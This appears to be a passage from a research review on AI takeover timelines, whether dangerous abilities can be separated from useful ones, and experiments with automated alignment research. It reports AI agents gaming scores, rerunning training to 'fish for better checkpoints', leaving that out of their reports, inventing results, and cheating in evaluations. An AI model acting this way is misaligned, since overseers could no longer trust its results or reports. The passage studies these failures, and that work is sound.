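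| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Lower, for AI research | Date | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | "Likely" | Too recent |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | Lower, for AI research | Date | Matches best AI researchers within about two years | None | Too recent |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Upper, takeover | Date | Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | Too recent |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Neither; speed of crossing | Date | Intelligence explosion within three years | 10–20% | Too recent |

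### Turning a gap in ability into time

Greenblatt's task lengths give a rough estimate of the window's width. Suppose the window opens with 10x AIs at 2 days (16 working hours) and closes with AIs that dominate top experts at one working year (2,000 hours). The upper task length is 125 times the lower, or about seven doublings.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time on METR's tasks at around 210 days. At that pace, seven doublings take four years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, which shortens the seven doublings to 2.1 years. If 10x AIs also make progress 3.2 times as fast, as Greenblatt guessed, the seven doublings take eight months.

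The last figure counts some of AI's help twice, because AI was already contributing to the recent pace. But it also assumes a constant speed-up of 3.2, when better AIs would presumably increase it. Greenblatt also wrote "over a year" for the top level, so the true distance may be more than seven doublings. The spread from eight months to four years comes entirely from assumptions about speed and doesn't include disagreement about where the edges are.

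### Why the estimates don't line up

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the kind of task. Greenblatt estimated in the spring that AIs could handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's when the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. He had expected a factor of four. On tasks drawn at random from the work of AI companies, he thought the length was a half to a third as long as on METR's. If we apply those factors to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, we get six working weeks on the easily checked tasks, which is far beyond Greenblatt's 10x level, and 4 to 6 hours on the company tasks, which is close to his 3x level.

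METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns of the same thing on a larger scale. METR expects lengths to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. It draws its tasks mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which leaves out the political skill in Patel's example. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite task length corresponds to fully automated coding, and if none does, the top of the scale can't be given as a number.

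Forecast dates are also hard to compare because they depend on how the milestone is worded. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Forecasters measure speed-ups against different baselines. Greenblatt's original levels use the AI that was public in January 2023, his parity milestone uses the AI of 2020, and METR's assessment uses Anthropic's own earlier pace.

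The estimates also concern different harms. Rogero and Christiano considered takeover, while METR's judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered automated research and rogue replication. None of these forecasts gives a date or task length for mass-casualty misuse. The companies' official thresholds for that harm describe the relevant abilities in words.

The estimates also assume different defences, which most forecasters don't specify. Cotra's last milestone assumes that countries have already given AI control of their armies. Christiano's figures assume that the present trajectory continues, in which case he thinks the leading laboratories couldn't keep their systems from being stolen. Greenblatt's labour multiplier describes an AI's value to its employer and doesn't specify what defences the AI would face.

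None of these authors gives a task length, a labour speed-up or a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at which takeover becomes possible, or at which AI starts to do transformative alignment research, as opposed to research on making AI more capable. None of them has estimated how far a particular defence would raise the upper edge, in ability or in months.

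## Whether useful and dangerous abilities can be separated

If an AI's abilities all rise together, developers have to hope that it becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. They can widen the window if they can raise some abilities while holding others back, but Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars implies that they mostly can't. Researchers have tested this indirectly, by checking which scores rise together across many models, and directly, by training models without specific kinds of knowledge.

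### How one number can stand for many abilities

Suppose four models take a biology test and a coding test. Of the two older models, A scores 20 in biology and 40 in coding, and B scores 40 and 20. Of the two newer models, C scores 60 and 80, and D scores 80 and 60. The average of all eight scores is 50. We can measure how much the scores vary by adding up their squared distances from 50, which gives 4,000.

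Replacing each model's two scores with their average gives 30 for A and B and 70 for C and D. All eight numbers are then 20 away from 50, and the squares of these distances add up to 3,200. One number per model therefore accounts for 80% of the variation, and the other 20% comes from the models' particular strengths.

Statisticians call that one number a common factor. With many tests, they look for the weighted average of scores that accounts for the most variation. In each generation, the model that is better at biology is worse at coding. The common factor still accounts for 80% of the variation, but only because the new models beat the old ones at both, so the high share doesn't show that biology and coding are almost the same ability.

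### What real benchmarks show

The common factor in real data is about as large as in this example. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) got 90% for 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. For people taking intelligence tests, the figure is usually 40–60%.

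Much of this could reflect the passage of time, as it does in the example. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend over time from each test and compared how far models were above or below it. The common factor still accounted for 77%, so models that are ahead of their time on one test tend to be ahead on the others too. In the four-model example, no common factor would remain, because the strengths within each generation are exact opposites.

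One reason may be model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. When developers train models on almost every subject, the bigger ones do better at almost all tasks. That doesn't tell us what a big model would be like if its developer left some subjects out of the training.

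The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among the four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer also looked at the scores left over after removing the common factor. Leftover scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science tended to rise together, as did those on school arithmetic and writing code. For its overall level, a model that was unusually good at arithmetic was usually weak at the hard science questions. The leftover scores had an average correlation of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general ability. But a model's leftover scores on five tests have to roughly cancel out, and this alone pushes their average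 correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The grouping of the tests is therefore better evidence of specialisation than the average correlation.

When tests are more varied, specific skills can account for more of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index captures only about half of the variation, though some of the rest is noise. Models score higher on the second component, which is barely distinguishable from chance, if they are good at working as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models.

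Epoch AI offers two explanations of why one factor accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on each separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't, at that time, become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

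The difference matters a great deal for the width of the window. In a contingent world, a developer could keep a model poor at manipulating people by not spending money to improve that ability. In a deep world, the developer would have to remove the ability afterwards or prevent the model from using it.

### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

None of those tests covers anything very dangerous. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured general ability by extracting a common factor from twelve ordinary benchmarks, and compared it with scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. This is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself secret or directly harmful. Across 26 chat models, general ability correlated with scores on the test's biology (0.875), chemistry (0.811) and cybersecurity (0.860) questions.

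These figures are high, but an ordinary benchmark would get roughly the same. The common factor accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the ordinary tests, so a typical test's correlation with it was about √0.708, or 0.84. Hazardous knowledge behaved like any other subject the models had read about. The models date from 2024 or earlier and varied greatly in size, which tends to raise every correlation. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates has the same effect, since models made years apart rank similarly on almost any test, while models from the same few months may not.

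Specialising a model in something else doesn't remove this knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a model built for programming scored 78.1% on the biology part of the test, while three comparison models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the programming model had about 86% of the best model's advantage over chance.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous chemical and biological abilities, concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates a model's operational knowledge of hazards unless evaluators separate the two. It sorts its questions by how specific they are to a hazard, and one model was 16.8 percentage points less accurate on the questions about enabling capabilities than on the whole set. A model can have a large gap like this even if general and hazard-specific scores are highly correlated across models.

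### Training a model without the knowledge

Correlations describe what happens when nobody tries to separate the abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them by filtering the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For others, they first removed documents on dual-use biology, which can be used for both good and harm. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

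They measured the result with the same weapons-related biology test, but had to fix it first. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model couldn't compare the choices. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering didn't noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or ordinary biology.

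The filtered models also resisted recovering the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times as much retraining as earlier defences, which developers add after training, had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much computing for a determined attacker, who might have more trouble finding good data.

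The filtered models could still answer questions, though, when given a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but could read and reason about biology, so a model that can search the web may recover much of what the filter removed. The models were also not very capable overall. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it got half of the original test right, far below the scores of the models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

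Anthropic ran a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models they describe as medium-sized. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's advantage over chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on the harmless tests did not drop significantly. The researchers didn't test whether retraining would restore the knowledge. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, the results also don't show how well filtering would work on a model with strong knowledge of the subject.

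| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium"; no number given |
| Hazardous knowledge | About chance on the stricter test | 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25% |
| General scores | No noticeable loss | No significant loss |
| Later retraining | Resisted 10,000 steps | Not tested |

Researchers disagree about whether filtering will work on much larger models. Rathi (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to keep models from learning medicine while still teaching them biology, and found that the method became more effective as models got larger. This is encouraging because medicine and biology are about as hard to separate as useful and hazardous biology.

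Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained why the company nevertheless decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had a small effect on what the models could do. Removing enough to make a real difference would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful for science. Wei also expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools.

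A researcher who had worked on *Deep Ignorance* found this useful but incomplete, since Wei gave no figures for how much harmless knowledge the company lost or how carefully it had filtered. The researcher suggested making two models from one filtered base. Nearly everyone would use the first, and only registered scientists could use the second, which would be trained further on the removed material. This widens the window for most users without taking the tool away from biologists. It does not reduce the risk from the second model itself, or from someone stealing that model.

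### Why a reasoning skill is harder to remove

A fact about a particular virus appears in only a few documents, so a developer can find them and leave them out of the training data. The ability to work out why an experiment failed is harder to remove, because a model can learn it from chemistry papers, repair manuals, detective stories and bug reports, and then apply it to subjects that none of them mention. Leaving out everything that teaches this ability would remove most of what makes the model useful.

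O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from few documents, while a propensity doesn't require precise knowledge.

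A model that reasons well enough may also work out the knowledge that the filter removed. People originally discovered this science without reading about it, and a model that understands the surrounding chemistry might do the same. For now, rediscovery would be slower and less reliable than remembering. But the protection weakens as models improve, so filtering probably raises the upper edge of the window most for models whose other abilities are well below it.

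This limits what we can learn about takeover from the experiments. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may be much less helpful to a novice who wants a weapon, because knowledge is a large part of what the novice lacks. But the abilities that matter for takeover, such as planning, deception and finding ways around obstacles, are mostly skills rather than knowledge. No experiment of this kind has shown that developers can remove these skills from a model and still have it do research well.

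### The dispute over narrow training

Filtering changes the text a model is trained on. Most recent progress has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In 2026 a reviewer of Yudkowsky's list of reasons for doom argued that results from this stage had refuted the comparison with cars, at least in the sense that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on practice tasks for particular fields. The reviewer argued that when they spend more on one skill, models improve at it much faster than at anything else. If skills carried over easily, companies could train models on mathematics alone, where practice problems are easy to make, and the models would also become good at law and programming.

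A critic replied that the reviewer was comparing the wrong models. Models of the same generation differ according to what their developers trained them on, but each generation is better than the last at nearly everything. The four-model example fits this pattern, since C and D have opposite strengths and both beat A and B on both tests. The critic thought that special training could push one skill slightly past the general frontier, but not far. A model trained only on mathematics would soon stop improving even at mathematics, because it would learn the quirks of its practice problems instead of methods that work elsewhere.

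The critic and the reviewer disagreed less than it seemed, since the critic agreed that a company wanting better mathematics today should mostly buy more mathematics problems. Another participant, who had thought there was some chance that the first reasoning models' gains would extend to everything, sided more with the reviewer after seeing that they didn't. Amodei, by contrast, has said in an interview that he expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern as earlier training, in which models began to generalise only after developers trained them on a wide enough range of text.

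The participants in the exchange had no numbers that could settle the question. The most useful number would be the share of the gain from coding practice that carries over to other kinds of work. They assumed that AI companies have measured this.

Even if the reviewer is right that useful and dangerous abilities can be separated, that may not help. Companies choose tasks that are valuable and easy to score, which has made models especially good at programming and AI research. The critic listed both among the abilities we would rather models didn't have. Alignment research is harder to score. The reviewer answered that developers can also train models on short safety tasks, such as spotting when another model has cheated, and that they aren't training models to manipulate people or take over the world. Both points are fair, but if abilities can be separated, developers can choose which ones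 to advance, and so far they have mostly funded the ones that shorten the time available.

### A region instead of a line

If abilities can vary independently, the window is a region in a space of many abilities rather than a range on a single scale. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz describes such a space, with one dimension for each ability. One boundary marks the combinations that are enough for a catastrophe, and another marks those that are enough to deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence. Between them is a "Goldilocks zone". Mateusz conjectures that people can safely get the main benefits from systems that stay inside it.

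Suppose a catastrophe requires at least 70 out of 100 in both hacking and persuasion, and a medical breakthrough requires 90 in biology. A model that scores 75 in all three is dangerous but can't make the breakthrough. A model that scores 95 in biology, 40 in hacking and 30 in persuasion can make the breakthrough and is safe, although its average score is lower. Systems in the zone have what Mateusz calls "spiked" profiles. They are very good at some things and poor at others, so each is useful only in certain fields.

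One of the examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells. It has to understand the literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at modelling people's psychology or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is already of great scientific value even though it can do very little else.

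A common factor in test scores doesn't rule out such profiles. Mateusz points out that human abilities also have one, yet people with dyslexia or dyscalculia can have severe difficulty in one area and intact general intelligence. Some of the post's other evidence is dated. It cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that answered PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses properly, and developers tend to fix gaps like that. A gap is safe to rely on only if nobody has a reason to close it or somebody actively maintains it. The whole system also has to stay in the zone, since tools and surrounding software can supply an ability that the model lacks.

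This approach doesn't suit some kinds of work. For an AI software engineer, Mateusz lists programming as a required ability and planting hidden vulnerabilities as a forbidden one, but a good programmer can hardly avoid knowing how to plant them. Mateusz also concedes that the approach can't be used to automate alignment research as a whole, because setting a safe bound requires understanding the field well enough to know what could go wrong, and people don't yet. Some subtasks might qualify if people can reliably oversee them or check the results.

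This is a serious concession, because many plans would use AI in the window mainly for alignment research. The AI could still give lower levels of help, such as running experiments that people have specified, but it could not take over the field. The post also leaves open how large and stable the zone is, and whether it exists at all.

### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cruder division that might be easier to enforce. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (a broad range of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at mental work). Aguirre wants governments to prevent that combination at and beyond human level, and developers to build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. For example, a highly intelligent system for designing proteins could work alone because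 it isn't general, while a system that gave highly intelligent answers on every subject would need people to act on them.

Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computing power developers use to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability. Under this proposal, no one has to find and delete a dangerous skill, and the rules are much easier to write into law than a boundary among hundreds of abilities.

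Its weakness is that the three properties are more valuable together. Mateusz raises this objection to tool AI in general, arguing that a system that acts by itself is often more useful than one that only advises, so whoever controls it has a reason to bend the rule. Companies have since worked hard to make their most general models work alone for longer. Turning a general adviser into an agent may take little more than software that lets it carry out its own suggestions, so a rule that relies on low autonomy would have to govern how people use a model as well as how they train it.

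The proposal also protects better against takeover than against misuse. A system with no autonomy can still explain a dangerous procedure to a person who intends to follow it. Preventing its use for weapons would require a further measure, such as leaving the relevant biology out of the model's training.

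## Experiments on how much research current models can do

To use the window, people need to know how much research today's models can do. Stories about what AI has contributed are a poor guide because reports are biased towards successes, as METR (2026) pointed out in July. Several groups have since run controlled tests, giving research problems to AI agents (models that plan and act by themselves, using tools) and comparing the results with human work.

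The agents did best on outcome-gradable tasks, whose results a computer can score automatically and reliably. They mostly did badly when the hard part was judging whether the work was good. This matters for the window's lower edge because a lot of alignment research has no automatic score.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AIs that are more capable than they are. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they use a small, weak model in place of the human. The weak model labels a set of training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model then has to learn the task from those labels.

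In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the main test, the student had to say which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The score is called "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

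Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on correct labels. If the student is trained on the teacher's labels and gets 65%, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so the score is 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. In the example, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

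The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The two people were tuning methods that others had published, while the agents could invent new ones. If the people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also had some human help. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction, the team improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few approaches. Even so, 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement on this measure, and people would like to delegate work that takes a specialist a week.

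The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they didn't need the teacher. On a coding version, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some trained the same method repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result, and some inferred hidden answers from changes in their scores. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

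Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods, developed on chat data, also worked on mathematics and coding. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had scored 0.78, estimates how often the teacher's labels are wrong for each type of example, combines this with the student's predictions, and trains on the resulting best guesses. Performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they did a poor job of extracting the model's predictions, so the idea may still be good. But so far the near-perfect result on a small model hasn't produced a measurable gain on a model that people use.

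### Ten alignment failures

The experiment on ten known alignment failures followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on one failure at a time. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. It then looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

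Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares into one score with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of methods with uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. A method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, regardless of its results on the others. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

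The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures, proposed 30 ideas covering seven of them. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

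The 20% and 85% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85% is an average, over several runs, of the best of many attempts. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That proposal, one person's untested idea, therefore closed about 71% of the gap if "20% better" means a fifth better, or about 65% if it means 20 percentage points.

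The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and never saw how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Using the geometric mean puts untested proposals at a further disadvantage, because failing to improve on a single benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these differences and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They take it to support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

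Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea reached about the same scores as thirty in which the agent chose its own direction. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, but in that one people spread the agents across loosely described directions rather than starting each run from one specific proposal.

The claim that the methods preserved general ability is weakly supported, because the test used to check it, which measured instruction following, could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The methods therefore probably reduced general ability somewhat.

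Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to what plans for the window require. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried over 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

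This is the closest thing so far to a test of Greenblatt's hope that weaker AIs can help align the next ones. But the step up was small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the early Opus scored 158, a difference of about seven weeks at the recent pace of progress. Sonnet was also optimizing directly against Petri, the test that produced the 65%, in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the response. Claude models did the research on a Claude model, and in the main experiment Claude played both of Petri's roles, so a blind spot shared by all Claude models could go unnoticed.

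Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The method also needs a benchmark to optimize against, and there may be none for failures that are rare or first appear in a more powerful model. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and then each attempt would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

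### Choosing the next experiment

Research also requires deciding which experiment to run next, which is part of what researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. It separated the skill from programming by having the model under test only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

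Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, were recruited and given the same coding agent and limits. At least two tried each problem, and the better attempt became the baseline. A model's efficiency was measured by how much less computing it needed to match the expert. If the expert reached a score in 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

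The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The quality of the final result rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. Both trends can be true because improvement on a problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert gets close to a score of 100 after 20 hours and reaches it after 40. A slightly better researcher might reach 100 after 20 hours and 103 after 40, which makes them twice as efficient but their result only 3% better. So the fast trend shows how quickly AI can save computing time on problems like these, and the slow one is a better guide to whether it can find things that the experts couldn't.

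On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, so the model had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could see their scores, so the comparison understates how well the models would do against people without that information.

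Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by how original their ideas were. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either, so the result doesn't show that AI can't invent. Forty hours on a single chip may be a bad setting for invention by either AI or people.

The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

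### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI designed to require invention. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. The existing technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method or had internet access.

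Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading. Its technique slowed training considerably, and its small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

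The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly recreating the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to recreate it but stopped after several bad results. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

The test is limited because it covers only one human invention, which people already knew had worked, and most human attempts at a new training method also fail. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's models could do, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

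### Two rejected papers

That last detail comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who left Fable 5 out of their experiment because of it. They wanted to test research that no program can score. They found two teams with papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each team's central question to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model learned from. The answers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. Members of the two teams then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

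The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 out of six. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers said these resembled their own early approaches.

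The agents struggled when those ideas failed. They tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly, and settled for reporting that nothing had worked. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and then concluded that no such signal could work.

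Kirgis and colleagues had also told the agents to get reviews from AI tools. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't start again, although they had the time and money to do so.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way. But the sample was only two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted its results.

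### Is grading what makes the difference?

| Study | What judged the work | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Automatic score | Two researchers, seven days: 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks and automated audits | 30 proposals, with no chance to revise | Agents ahead on all seven failures compared |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Automatic score | Best expert attempt on each problem | 2.3 times as efficient |
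| Owen and Bye | Automatic score, checked by people | One published method | 15% of its gain, and none |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | The standard of a leading conference | Two rejections |

The pattern is fairly clear, but these studies can't establish its cause. They used different models and budgets, and beating the results of two people's week of tuning is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. The best test of the cause is Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, which hid the scores from the model but kept the problems the same. Efficiency roughly halved, as we would expect if scores matter, but four problems are too few to be sure.

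Epoch AI's test doesn't fit the pattern well, because its agents had a clear score to improve and still did badly. In the successful experiments, agents could also make a lot of progress by trying many variations on known methods. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a new variation about every half hour, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. An automatic score seems to help most when small changes lead to progress. When the next improvement requires a new idea, an agent can learn from the score that it has failed, but not what to try instead.

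Kirgis and colleagues' results also suggest that judging isn't the whole problem, since their agents had a reviewer that found many of the right faults but couldn't make good use of its feedback. If AI reviewers are reliable, developers could train models against their verdicts, and research that now seems hard to grade would become much more like the tasks agents are good at. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

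Direct evidence on AI judgement is discouraging so far. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, Fable's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the model may be barely better than guessing. The researchers often disagreed too. Nobody knows which of the proposals would have worked, and a model that matched the researchers perfectly would also inherit their mistakes.

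The same weakness appears outside AI research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports on nine agents that wrote 135 follow-up papers on unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. An integrity check found problems in 114 of them, most often claims about work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such misreporting in their agents' final papers. They had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the draft.

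Automatic scores aren't always trustworthy either. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. Research can be graded only if the score is hard to fake, and preventing faking gets harder as models get better at finding loopholes.

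### How far up the ladder

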